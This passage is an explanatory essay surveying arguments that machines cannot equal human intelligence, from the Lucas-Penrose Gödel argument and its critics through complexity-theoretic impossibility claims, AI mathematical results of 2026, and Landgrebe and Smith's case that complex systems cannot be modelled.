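People probably do know that simple systems are consistent. Hardly anyone doubts the consistency of Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for whole numbers. The logician Gerhard Gentzen proved it using assumptions from outside the system. People can therefore see that the Gödel sentence of Peano arithmetic is true, but a computer that starts from the usual axioms of set theory can prove the same sentence. To show that no machine could match them, people would have to recognise the consistency of whichever system captured all of their own mathematical reasoning.

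The philosopher Paul Benacerraf argued in 1967 that a formal system that captures human arithmetical ability might be too complicated for anyone to construct its Gödel sentence, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*. On his view, Lucas has shown only that either no formal system captures this ability or people cannot understand the one that does. Lucas replied that other mathematicians and computers could help him construct the sentence. Even if they did, he would still have to know that the system was consistent.

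Lucas gives three reasons for thinking that people are consistent: they drop contradictions when they notice them, they won't assert just anything, and they have to assume their own consistency to think at all. These are good reasons to trust human reasoning in general, but they don't establish that it is consistent. Lucas himself mentions that naive set theory, which was deeply embedded in common-sense thinking, turned out to be inconsistent. A machine could also rely on its own reasoning without being able to prove it consistent.

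In *Satan stultified*, a reply to Benacerraf first published in 1968, Lucas (2003) accepted that the argument cannot be purely mathematical and needs philosophical premises. This concession is important because the theorem, though certain, doesn't include the premise that a mind can vouch for its own consistency.

### A sentence that Lucas cannot assert

The philosopher C. H. Whiteley did not claim that the mind was a machine, but he thought that Lucas was trying to settle the matter with a "logical conjuring-trick", as he put it in *Minds, Machines and Godel* (1962). His reply turns the trick on its inventor. Consider this sentence:

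> Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence.

Suppose Lucas asserts the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." If it is true, he has been inconsistent by asserting it. If it is false, he has asserted a falsehood. A consistent Lucas therefore cannot assert it, which makes it true. Everyone else can assert it consistently, and a laptop can print it. By Lucas's own reasoning, he is not an adequate model of a laptop, because the laptop can produce a truth that he cannot.

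A similar problem arises even if Lucas can see that the sentence is true without being able to say it. We can change "cannot consistently assert" to "does not believe." If Lucas believes the new sentence, it is false. If he doesn't, it is true, and he has missed a truth that is obvious to everyone else.

Whiteley's sentence mentions a particular person, whereas Gödel's sentence $G(S)$ is about whole numbers, so Whiteley's does not show that people have a blind spot in arithmetic. But it does show that an outsider can easily have access to a truth that the subject lacks, without being a more powerful kind of thinker. Lucas is an outsider when he considers the machine's Gödel sentence. To learn anything about the limits of his own mind, he would have to consider the Gödel sentence of the system that describes him.

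### Machines that make mistakes

Turing gave another reply in a 1947 lecture, long before Lucas wrote. He said that a machine expected to be infallible cannot also be intelligent, and that the theorems do not limit how intelligent a machine could be if it is allowed to make mistakes.

Mathematicians make mistakes. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and no one found the flaw until Percy Heawood did 11 years later. Lucas doesn't think this helps the mechanist. He argues that human errors are like a machine's occasional malfunctions, and that a fallible machine that corrected itself would still be subject to Gödel's theorem. Only a fundamentally inconsistent machine would escape the theorem, and it could derive any statement at all.

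The philosopher Hilary Putnam disagreed, and he seems to be right. Putnam (1995), reviewing Penrose's *Shadows of the Mind*, points out that a program which simulates a mathematician must be able to withdraw earlier conclusions, and that Gödel's theorem doesn't apply to such programs. The theorem covers statements that a procedure lists once and for all. Suppose a machine announces a result on Monday and withdraws it on Friday. Its announcements may contradict one another even if the results it never withdraws are consistent. But in general no program can list only the results that are never withdrawn, because it would have to predict which results the machine will withdraw. So the results that the machine never withdraws need not be the theorems of any formal system, even though it always follows definite rules.

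In *Beyond the Doubting of a Shadow*, Penrose (1996) replies that individual mistakes are irrelevant because he is concerned with what mathematicians can perceive in principle. He says that they can correct their errors because they have access to an ideal standard of proof. Putnam objects that this changes the subject from actual mathematicians to an idealised one. Finding the program that a real mathematician's brain runs would be a different achievement from finding a program for ideal mathematics, and AI only has to match real mathematicians.

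### Penrose's first argument

Penrose based the argument on Turing's work on the halting problem in his 1989 book, and presented it at much greater length in 1994. The argument considers a program $A$ designed to identify computations that never stop. Given the numbers $q$ and $n$, $A$ stops only when it has established that program number $q$ runs for ever on input $n$. It may not identify every such computation, but it is assumed to be sound, meaning that the ones it does identify never stop.

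When both of $A$'s inputs are the same number, its computation depends on only that number, so it must be some program on the numbered list, say number $k$. Running program $k$ on the input $k$ is therefore the same computation as running $A$ on the pair $(k,k)$. If that computation stopped, $A$ would have given the false result that it never stops. Since $A$ is sound, the computation must run for ever. Someone who knows that $A$ is sound can work this out, but $A$ never produces that result.

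Penrose concludes that human mathematicians do not use a "knowably sound" algorithm to discover mathematical truth. His critics mostly accept this, but Putnam and Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, both think it leaves open the obvious possibility that people use a sound algorithm but can't know that it is sound.

Penrose finds this implausible. He argues that an algorithm for mathematics would reduce to axioms and simple rules, and that mathematicians would not rely on rules they found dubious. Chalmers replies that the algorithm might be a simulation of a whole human brain. In theory, one could convert such a program into axioms and rules, but the rules might be as complicated as the brain itself, and nobody could tell by inspection whether they were valid. Putnam imagines the program printed in a book the size of the New York telephone book. People could hold it and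 still have no idea whether everything the program would prove was true.

Penrose also finds it very hard to see how natural selection could have produced such an algorithm, since the ability to handle advanced set theory correctly did nothing for the survival of our remote ancestors. He suggests that evolution favoured a general, non-computational capacity for understanding. But a general capacity for learning would explain the same facts, and the evolutionary argument does not show that it must be non-computational.

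### "I am F"

Penrose's 1994 book contains another argument, which Chalmers considers much better and which most reviewers missed. It doesn't require anyone to inspect an algorithm and see that it is sound. A hypothetical mathematician, Ada, is considering a formal system $F$. "I am $F$" is shorthand for the claim that $F$ captures every method of proof she could ever use.

1. Ada supposes that she is $F$.
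2. She knows that her methods of proof are sound, so on this supposition $F$ is sound.
3. Let $F'$ be $F$ with the extra axiom "I am F". On her supposition the axiom is true, so $F'$ is sound as well.
4. It follows that the Gödel sentence $G(F')$ is true, and that $F'$ cannot prove it.
5. But Ada has just derived $G(F')$ by using her own methods and the supposition that she is $F$, and $F'$ contains exactly those resources. So $F'$ *can* prove it.
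6. This is a contradiction, so Ada is not $F$. The same reasoning works for every other formal system.

Chalmers could find no simple error here, but he came to think that the problem is step 2. With help from Daryl McCullough, he showed that if Ada is certain of her own consistency, her beliefs become contradictory, even if she isn't a formal system. His proof uses a sentence $H$ that is equivalent to "Ada does not believe $H$". (Gödel's trick with code numbers can produce one.) If Ada believed $H$, she would conclude that she didn't believe it. She would also know that she did, so her beliefs would be contradictory. Ada can work this out, so she knows that if she is consistent, she doesn't believe $H$. Since she is certain that she is consistent, she concludes that she doesn't believe $H$. That is equivalent to $H$, so she believes $H$ too, and her beliefs are contradictory.

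The proof never assumes that Ada's thinking is computable. Chalmers infers that Penrose blamed the wrong assumption for his contradiction, and that the assumption to reject is Ada's certainty that she is sound.

Penrose had a good answer to this, which was to restrict the argument to sentences claiming that a particular computation never stops. A Gödel sentence can take this form, because it is equivalent to the claim that a search for its proof would never end, but Chalmers's sentence about Ada's beliefs need not. Penrose imagines a being that asserts a sentence of this kind exactly when the sentence is true. No computer could do this, because it would amount to solving the halting problem, but the being could believe in its own soundness without contradicting itself.

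So certainty about one's own soundness is not always contradictory. But this only makes Penrose's premise possible, and he needs it to be true. His argument shows that nobody can be a formal system and also know for certain that their methods are sound. Someone who thinks the mind is a computer can reply that people lack this knowledge, and the history of mathematics supports that reply. Gottlob Frege was confident in his foundations for arithmetic until Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in them.

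### Gödel's own conclusion

Gödel was more careful than either Lucas or Penrose. In a lecture in 1951, which Feferman quotes, he concluded that at least one of two things must be true:

- the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, even within pure mathematics; or
- there are absolutely unsolvable problems about Diophantine equations, which are polynomial equations that call for whole-number solutions.

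"Absolutely unsolvable" means that no proof the human mind could conceive would settle the problem. The reasoning is that if some machine captured all of human mathematics, its Gödel sentence would be a truth that people could never prove, and any such sentence can be rewritten as a statement about an equation.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lucas believed that Gödel rejected the second option and so privately agreed with him. But Gödel did not claim to have proved this. Penrose reports that Gödel could not rule out a "theorem-proving machine" that matched human mathematical understanding, and that people might even discover one by experiment without ever being able to see that it was sound. The logician George Boolos thought the disjunction was less clear than it looks, because it isn't obvious what it means to say that a mind is a finite machine.

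Penrose found the idea of mathematical truths beyond human reach disturbing, and says he was "enormously gratified" as a student to learn that Gödel's theorem does not imply that such truths exist. But the theorem doesn't rule them out either. Human brains are finite, so it would not be very surprising if some truths about numbers were permanently out of our reach.

### New physics in the brain

Lucas stopped at the conclusion that the mind isn't a machine, but Penrose also wants a scientific explanation. If mathematical understanding is not computable and takes place in the brain, then something in the brain must obey laws that no computer could simulate. Known physics doesn't seem to contain such laws, so he predicts a revolution in physics at least as large as the one from Newton to Einstein.

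Penrose expects the revolution to come from joining quantum theory to gravity. In quantum theory a particle can be in a superposition, a combination of several states at once. He proposes that gravity makes superpositions unstable, so each one collapses into a single state after a certain time, and that a non-computable rule determines the outcome. He and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff suggested that the brain uses these collapses in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside its cells. Penrose admits that nobody has yet discovered the theory, and that his reasons for expecting it to be non-computable are "far from conclusive".

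The brain is an unpromising place for this. The vision scientist Stanley Klein objected that it is too warm and its proteins are too floppy. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark estimated that the surroundings would destroy a superposition there, a process called decoherence, in between $10^{-20}$ and $10^{-13}$ seconds. Neurons take at least a thousandth of a second to do anything, so even his longest estimate was ten billion times too short.

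In 2002, Hameroff and the physicists Scott Hagan and Jack Tuszyński replied that Tegmark had calculated the lifetime of a different superposition from the one in their theory. Their corrected figure was $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ seconds. This is still ten to a hundred times too short, but they suggested that the ordered water around microtubules and other forms of protection might make up the difference. Their reply makes Tegmark's calculation less decisive, but it isn't evidence that the brain uses superpositions to think.

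Even if the brain does use quantum effects, that wouldn't be enough for Penrose. Known quantum effects could make a brain hard to simulate, but not impossible. Penrose needs a new, non-computable law as well as long-lived superpositions, and his main reason for believing in the law is the argument from Gödel's theorem. If that argument fails, there is little other reason to accept his proposed physics.

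Penrose has not abandoned the view. In FQxI's *Are Quantum & Consciousness Connected?*, a 2024 conversation posted as a video in November 2026, he explains why he thinks consciousness goes beyond computable physics.

### What machine proofs can show

Penrose also predicted in 1996 that sensitive enough questioning would, in most cases, eventually reveal that a computer lacked genuine understanding. Feferman rejected the argument from Gödel's theorem but agreed that machines cannot share the understanding that mathematicians rely on to find proofs. He pointed out that mathematicians don't work by listing every possible proof until they reach the one they want.

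Language models don't work that way either, and in 2026 they became very good at finding proofs. Pagel (2026) reports in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude and published the proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. This proof is especially relevant because the hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that a certain program, which searches for a counterexample, never stops, and Penrose restricts his argument to sentences of this kind. Results like this are strong evidence against the claim that mathematical insight is beyond machines in practice, although a human mathematician was involved in this one.

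One can still deny that the machine understood anything. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that a real proof has to be intelligible and give people insight, and they think the AI proofs have not done this. That would be a serious shortcoming for mathematics, but it concerns what people get out of a proof and doesn't identify a theorem that machines cannot prove.

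The new proofs don't refute Lucas either, who expected machines to outperform people at most things. They also don't affect Gödel's theorem, which never ruled them out, because a proof in Lean is a proof in a formal system. If Lean's system is consistent, it still has a Gödel sentence that it cannot prove. But machines are no longer confined to printing theorems. Aaronson (2026), in *LLMs and self-referentiality*, notes that current models can discuss Gödel's theorem better than most people can, although nobody had to build any special capacity for self-reference into them. A model can explain that Lean's Gödel sentence is true if the system is consistent, and then give the usual informal reasons for thinking that it is, which is as much as a human logician can do.

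## Can complexity theory rule out human-level AI?

Computational complexity theory studies how the resources needed to solve a problem grow with its size. Unlike Gödel's theorem, which is about what a program can never prove, it is about what programs can't do in a reasonable time. Someone who argues from complexity can therefore accept that a program with human abilities exists, and still hold that nobody will ever find it. Researchers published two such arguments in 2024, one about learning to behave like a person and the other about finding mathematical proofs, a task AI systems have since become very good at.

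### Hard problems and hard instances

Complexity theorists count a method as practical if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. This is called polynomial time, and a problem with no polynomial-time method is called intractable. For an input of size 100, a method that takes $n^2$ steps needs 10,000. A method that takes $2^n$ steps needs about $10^{30}$, which would take 40 trillion years at a billion steps a second.

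The standard example of a problem that seems intractable is satisfiability, or SAT. The input is a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to decide whether the letters can be set to true or false so that every condition holds. With 100 letters there are $2^{100}$ combinations to try, although each is quick to check. Problems whose solutions are quick to check form a class called NP. In 1971 Stephen Cook showed that a fast method for SAT would provide a fast method for every problem in NP. Any problem with this property is called NP-hard. Problems that have polynomial-time methods form the class P, and nobody knows whether P and NP are the same. Most complexity theorists believe they are different, so they treat NP-hard problems as intractable.

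NP-hardness is a property of an infinite family of inputs. If P and NP are different, no fast method gets every input right, but most inputs could still be easy, including all the ones anybody cares about. For example, SAT is easy if no condition mentions more than two letters. "A or B" means that if A is false, B must be true, and a computer can quickly follow chains of such implications to see whether they lead to a contradiction. A single instance can't be intractable in the formal sense, because some short program just prints its answer. So drawing a conclusion about the world from a hardness theorem requires showing that the inputs that occur in the world are the hard ones.

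### An engineer with perfect data

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues say they have proved that creating a system with human-like or human-level cognition is intractable. They accept that cognition is a form of computation, and therefore that some program can do what a person does. But they argue that finding such a program by machine learning would take an astronomical amount of time and data.

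They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has every advantage. Dr Ingenia can collect any number of examples of human behaviour, each of which pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. The examples contain no errors, and every learning method is available free of charge, including methods nobody has invented yet. The task, which they call AI-by-Learning, is to take samples from the distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of situations and behaviours and find a program $A$, no longer than some limit $K$, such that with probability at least $\delta(n)$

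$$P\bigl(A(s)\text{ is in }H_s\bigr)\ \ge\ q+\epsilon(n)$$

- $s$ is a situation drawn at random from $\mathcal{D}$ and written as a string of $n$ bits, and $A(s)$ is what the program does in it.
- $H_s$ is the set of behaviours that a person might show in situation $s$.
- $q$ is the chance of hitting on one of these by picking at random, which is the size of $H_s$ divided by the number of all possible behaviours.
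- $\epsilon(n)$ is the margin by which the program has to beat chance, and $\delta(n)$ is how often the learning has to succeed. Both can be tiny, as long as they shrink no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of $n$.

This is a very low bar. Suppose there are 1,000 possible behaviours, of which people might show 10 in any situation. Random guessing would then be right 1 per cent of the time. If $n$ is 100 and both margins are $1/n^2$, the program has to be right 1.01 per cent of the time, and Dr Ingenia has to find such a program in only one attempt out of 10,000.

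Van Rooij and colleagues prove that AI-by-Learning is intractable, a result they call the Ingenia theorem. They show that a fast method for AI-by-Learning would also solve another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, which they take to be intractable. In Perfect-vs-Chance, we are given samples, each a string of $n$ bits with one extra bit, and must work out which of two cases holds. Either a fast program of size at most $k$ predicts the extra bit perfectly, or no program of that size does noticeably better than tossing a coin. We are promised that one of the two is true.

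Ciphers show how it could be hard to tell whether a bit can be predicted perfectly or no better than by tossing a coin. Suppose a good cipher produces the extra bit from the string using a secret key. A short program that contains the key predicts every bit, but to anyone without the key the bits look random. The intractability result comes from *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (Hirahara, 2022), which settled a long-standing question by proving that learning efficient programs is NP-hard.

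The proof of the Ingenia theorem then goes like this:

1. Suppose that some fast learning method $M$ solves AI-by-Learning.
2. Take any instance of Perfect-vs-Chance. Treat its strings as situations and its extra bits as behaviours, set $K=k$, and run $M$ on the samples.
3. Test the resulting program on fresh samples. Do this many times and keep the program with the best score.
4. If a perfect program exists, $M$ will almost certainly have found one that beats chance. If no program of that size beats chance, $M$ can't have found one.
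5. The best score therefore reveals which case is true, and does so quickly. But Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable, so there is no such $M$.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system people build in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that fails to capture human behaviour even approximately. They say that if you think your AI is very human-like, you aren't testing it critically enough.

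### Is human behaviour one of the hard cases?

The trouble is in step 2. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) points out that $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of human behaviour in the story about Dr Ingenia, but in the proof it can be any distribution that a fast program can sample. A method might learn human behaviour very well but fail on ciphers. Running it on an arbitrary instance of Perfect-vs-Chance would then reveal nothing, so there would be no contradiction. The theorem does show that no fast method can learn every such distribution, but computer scientists have known roughly that since the 1980s.

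Because the proof uses no facts about people, the same steps would "prove" that no computer can learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. A neural network learned to do this in 2012. Guerzhoy also gives the simpler example of telling dark images from bright ones by their average brightness. The proof would apply equally to this task, which is certainly learnable.

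The theorem's very low bar also casts doubt on the paper's inference that existing AI systems don't reach it. Suppose the behaviours are typed replies. Nearly all strings of letters are gibberish, so the chance of picking a sensible reply at random is practically zero, and a language model that answers "What is the capital of France?" with "Paris" has done far better than that. This example doesn't contradict the theorem, which is about what happens as situations get longer without limit. But for the same reason, the theorem implies nothing about situations of any particular length, such as the ones people face.

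The theorem covers only distributions that a fast program can sample. Guerzhoy thinks van Rooij regards this restriction as significant, but it still allows a huge number of distributions that look nothing like human behaviour. Chess players, for example, follow the rules of chess, and people rarely write strings that break every rule of grammar. Nobody has the mathematical description of human behaviour that a proof about people would need.

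One could also defend the proof by arguing that people can carry out any algorithm with pen and paper, so their behaviour includes the hard cases. Someone could encrypt messages by hand, and a learner who never saw the key couldn't predict the results. Guerzhoy replies that this failure isn't interesting. The learning problem may become easy if the data include the person's working, and without it the learner lacks the information it needs. To match the person's abilities, a machine has to be able to encrypt messages too, but it doesn't have to guess what someone with a secret key will write.

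These difficulties extend beyond one paper. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness*, a 2025 paper on the limits of statistical learning, says that researchers have long struggled to connect NP-hardness with learning from data, because statistical problems inherently concern average cases, while NP-hardness concerns the worst case.

### No free lunch

Guerzhoy argues that a repaired proof would also have to deal with inductive bias, a learning method's tendency to favour some patterns before it has seen any data. The no-free-lunch theorems show why a learner needs such a bias.

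A test with four yes-or-no questions has 16 possible answer keys. Once a learner has seen the answers to three questions, two keys are left, one with "yes" for the last question and one with "no". So if all 16 keys are equally likely, every learner has a 50 per cent chance of getting the last question right, however clever it is. In the same way, no learning method is better than any other on average across every possible problem.

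But the problems people care about aren't a random selection from all possible problems. The convolutional network that learned ImageNet in 2012 looked for the same small patterns in every part of a picture, which amounts to assuming that a cat's ear looks much the same wherever it appears. That assumption works very well for photographs, though it would be useless if someone scrambled the pixels. The no-free-lunch theorems apply to human learners too, and people can still learn because their own biases suit the world they live in. So the theorems can't show that machines must learn less well than people.

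Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that human-level AI is learnable. He accepts that researchers may never find the right biases for it, but no theorem shows that they won't.

### The debate since 2024

*Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published the Ingenia theorem, published Guerzhoy's rebuttal in 2026. That year the group behind the theorem returned to it in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, which treats the result as established and says that the sun will die out before machine learning produces AGI. It doesn't explain why human behaviour should be one of the hard distributions, but it adds that when researchers analyse models of human thinking mathematically, they find that the models are either tractable but narrow, or general but intractable. This argument from experience is a reasonable summary of the models that cognitive scientists have written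 down, but it doesn't prove that every model must be one or the other. It is also weak evidence about neural networks, whose inner workings nobody wrote down.

The group responds to impressive AI systems by arguing that their likeness to people disappears under careful testing. That is often true, and it matters a lot to a psychologist who wants to use a language model in place of human volunteers. It matters less for judging ability, because AI-by-Learning requires a program to do what people would do, and a machine can differ from people by being better than they are. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* describes AlphaProof, a system that learned by attempting millions of problems in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Its feedback depended on whether its proofs were correct, not on whether they resembled a human's. At the 2024 International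 Mathematical Olympiad it solved three of the six problems, including the hardest. A companion system solved a fourth, which brought their combined score to that of a silver medallist. Even a sound proof that machines can't learn to imitate people wouldn't rule out training of this kind.

Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, raises a different objection to the claim that producing a system with human-level language is intractable. He points out that the Earth, a physical system, has already produced humans. Either the task is tractable, which he says would mean that P equals NP, or humans are the result of an exponentially unlikely accident. He would sooner doubt that P and NP differ than believe in such an accident.

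He acknowledges that a selection effect could explain the accident, as it could in Shulman and Bostrom's argument about evolution. There is also a third possibility, because evolution had to produce only one species, with brains of a limited size, and theorems about how the required computation grows don't determine how much a single case needs. A sceptic could then still accept the theorem and believe that P and NP differ, but would have to give up the claim that the theorem makes human-level AI infeasible.

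### Is finding proofs inherently hard?

The online post *10 quick takes about AGI* says that complexity theory implies nothing practical about the limits of AI or of people, since its results are mainly about fully general methods and what happens in the limit. Dean and Naibo (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty*, disagree, at least about mathematics. They argue roughly as follows:

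1. Finding proofs is a central goal of mathematics, and complexity theory accurately measures how hard it is.
2. The general problem is to decide, for any statement, whether the accepted axioms prove it. By the standards of the theory, this is extremely hard.
3. No computer that people can build and use will solve arbitrary instances of such a hard problem.
4. So AI won't substantially reduce the difficulty of finding proofs.

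A lot of mathematics supports the second premise. For any system strong enough for ordinary mathematics, no program can decide every statement, for reasons closely related to Gödel's theorem. Much weaker systems are also hard. Presburger arithmetic consists of statements about whole numbers that use addition but not multiplication. A program can decide all of them, but Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved in 1974 that there is a constant $c>0$ such that, for any such program and every large enough $n$, some statement of length $n$ takes more than $2^{2^{cn}}$ steps. When $cn$ is 10, that is more than $10^{308}$ steps. Unlike the belief that SAT is hard, this result doesn't depend on any unproved assumption.

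One objection is that mathematicians don't work on arbitrary statements. Dean and Naibo take this seriously and note that special cases can be easier. For example, there is a particularly quick test for whether a number of the form $2^m-1$ is prime. They say their argument's relevance would be in question if the problems mathematicians care about turned out to be much easier than the worst case. They also say it would be "highly germane" if automated methods had settled a long-standing open question, but in 2024 they knew of no high-profile example.

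They did know of some smaller successes. In 1997 the computer scientist William McCune reported that his program had solved the Robbins problem, open since the 1930s, by proving that three short axioms are enough to define a kind of structure called a Boolean algebra. In 2016 a program for solving SAT showed that if you colour each whole number from 1 to 7,825 red or blue, some Pythagorean triple, such as 3, 4 and 5, must end up all one colour.

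Dean and Naibo say that such methods are forms of brute-force search, and can therefore decide only statements of low logical complexity. Usually these are statements that some easily checked object exists, which a long enough search will confirm if they are true. In contrast, a search might refute Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but could never confirm it, because there would always be more even numbers to check.

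Dean and Naibo use the term "brute force" broadly, for any refinement of generating candidates and testing them. There are about $10^{2355}$ ways to colour 7,825 numbers with two colours, so the SAT program can't have tried them one by one. It eliminated vast numbers of them at a time. On Dean and Naibo's definition, a mathematician who tries one idea after another also uses brute force. The difficulty depends on how good the candidates are, and AlphaProof's training was a way of improving them.

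Logical form isn't much of a barrier either. To claim that certain axioms prove a statement is to claim that a proof exists, and a proof is easy to check. This holds for the Riemann hypothesis as well as the Robbins problem. The more serious barrier is the time it takes to find the proof.

### The mathematics of 2026

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the largest possible number grows only slightly faster than $n$. An internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in May 2026, and The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. The conjecture is about a rate of growth, so a disproof has to deal with arbitrarily large numbers of points, and no single arrangement could have refuted it.

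*Autonomous disproofs of the Erdős unit distance conjecture with GPT-5.5 Pro* shows how little search was necessary. OpenAI had released the model publicly nearly a month before announcing the result, so the solution could not have been in its training data, and web search was turned off. The model followed a fixed routine of brainstorming, carrying out a plan and reviewing the work. In all eight trials it produced a correct or essentially correct disproof, and the proofs differed. An average trial used about 107,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning, roughly the length of a novel, which is far too little to go through the candidates in a blind search.

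By July, Anthropic's model Fable had helped to find a three-dimensional counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. The conjecture concerns functions made of polynomials that take several numbers and return equally many. According to the conjecture, if such a function passes a certain test based on its derivatives, another set of polynomials will always undo it. Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but that brute force would have been very unlikely to find it. So the result has the simple logical form that Dean and Naibo describe, but it was still not easy to find.

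In October OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), but objected that the earlier human work behind it had not received proper credit. The proof covers half of a Millennium Prize problem, and the other half, the mass gap, was still open in late November. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude followed in November. Dean and Naibo had named that hypothesis as an example of a substantial open question, and a search through cases could only have refuted it.

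Four famous results could be unrepresentative, so a broader count is useful. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, the LessWrong writer djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. One would expect a larger share if AI were mainly good at searching for objects.

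None of this contradicts the theorems that Dean and Naibo rely on. No program can decide every mathematical statement. But their conclusion, that AI wouldn't substantially reduce the difficulty of finding proofs, now looks wrong. Their first premise is the weak point, because the difficulty of the general problem turned out to be a poor guide to the difficulty of the problems that mathematicians choose to work on. Dean and Naibo had recognised that this might be so.

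### The fall of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026 AI also overturned the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption in complexity theory that many researchers had relied on to show that problems were hard. It concerns 3-SAT, the version of SAT in which each condition mentions at most three letters. The hypothesis was that solving 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case: for some constant $\delta>0$, no method can solve every instance with $n$ letters in fewer than $2^{\delta n}$ steps.

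OpenAI released a refutation on 26 October. Lance Fortnow (2026), in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, writes that it came with a proof in Lean and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and reported that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm without human input. The $2^{o(n)}$ in the title means that the exponent grows more slowly than $n$. A running time of $2^{\sqrt{n}}$ would qualify. For 10,000 letters, that is $2^{100}$ steps instead of $2^{10{,}000}$, a huge improvement, but $2^{\sqrt{n}}$ is still not polynomial.

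A result that begins "if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true" is still valid reasoning, but it no longer gives anyone a reason to think a problem is hard. The hypothesis was a conjecture that many experts found convincing, and the claim that P and NP are different is another. *Quanta Magazine* reported in December 2026 that the P versus NP question was still open. Fortnow and Scott Aaronson both expect that P and NP differ, but Aaronson thinks a proof is not far off, while Fortnow doesn't expect to live to see one.

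The Ingenia theorem doesn't depend on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so the refutation doesn't apply to it. It depends instead on the assumption that some problems in NP have no polynomial-time method, even one that can make random choices and is occasionally wrong. Guerzhoy writes this as NP ⊄ BPP. The assumption is at least as strong as P ≠ NP, so proving P ≠ NP might not be enough to establish it.

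Even if the assumption is true, it implies only that the number of steps needed to solve an NP-hard problem eventually grows faster than any polynomial. That is a much weaker claim than exponential growth, and it doesn't justify saying that scaling up must use an astronomical amount of resources. For example, $n^{\log_2\log_2 n}$ eventually outgrows every polynomial, but when $n$ is 65,536 it is only $n^4$, or about $2\times10^{19}$ steps, which a chip doing $10^{15}$ steps a second would finish in about five hours. At the same size, $2^n$ has nearly 20,000 digits. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was the usual reason for expecting growth closer to $2^n$.

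## Is the brain too complex to be matched by a computer?

More computing power is no help to people who don't know what to run on it. Jobst Landgrebe, a scientist who founded a German AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith think that people will always be in this position with human intelligence. Landgrebe and Smith (2025), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, a book whose first edition came out in 2022, argue that human-level AI is impossible for mathematical reasons. In an essay of October 2026, Landgrebe and Smith restate the case, which goes roughly like this:

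1. A computer carries out algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models.
2. A computer can therefore reproduce a system's behaviour only if someone has an adequate model of that system.
3. Nobody can construct an adequate model of a complex system.
4. Human intelligence is the work of a complex system, namely the human organism in its natural and social surroundings.
5. So no computer can reproduce human intelligence.

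Much depends on the word "adequate". The philosopher Jonathan Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, quotes the book's definition, which counts a model as adequate if someone could use it to build a thing that meets a given set of requirements. The model can contain errors, as long as they don't matter for those requirements. Landgrebe and Smith accept that partial models of complex systems exist, and they say in *Why machines do not understand* (2023) that a computer can at best do for the mind what a forecast does for the weather.

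### Seven properties

A complicated system isn't necessarily complex in their sense. A microprocessor has billions of parts, but the parts follow strict rules and engineers can predict what it will do. Landgrebe and Smith call this kind of thing a logic system. Complex systems, in Simon's summary of the book, have seven properties:

- They evolve. Parts come and go, new kinds of part appear, and even the set of states the system could be in (its phase space) can change.
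- Their parts interact in ways that depend on what the parts are. Mass and velocity are enough to describe how bodies interact in Newton's mechanics, but each protein in a cell has its own role.
- Several of the basic physical forces act in them together, which the book calls force overlay.
- They are non-ergodic, so averages are a poor guide to what one of them will do.
- They are driven: a supply of energy stops them from settling down, as food does for an animal.
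- They depend on context, because the boundary between the system and its surroundings keeps moving.
- They are chaotic, so a tiny difference at the start can make a large difference later.

Rapaport (2023) notes in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* that the book also describes complex systems as those that nobody can model well enough for reliable use in technology. If this is the definition, step 3 is automatically true, but a brain could have all seven properties and still not count as complex, because someone might one day model it well enough.

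A system can have some of the properties and still be modelled usefully. The motion of three or more bodies under gravity can be chaotic, and there is no general formula for it. Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, points out that NASA's DART mission succeeded anyway. It hit an asteroid about 160 metres across and changed its path. Approximate models were good enough for that mission, but they aren't good enough to predict whether it will rain on your street at 3 p.m. a month from now.

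### A bet with two averages

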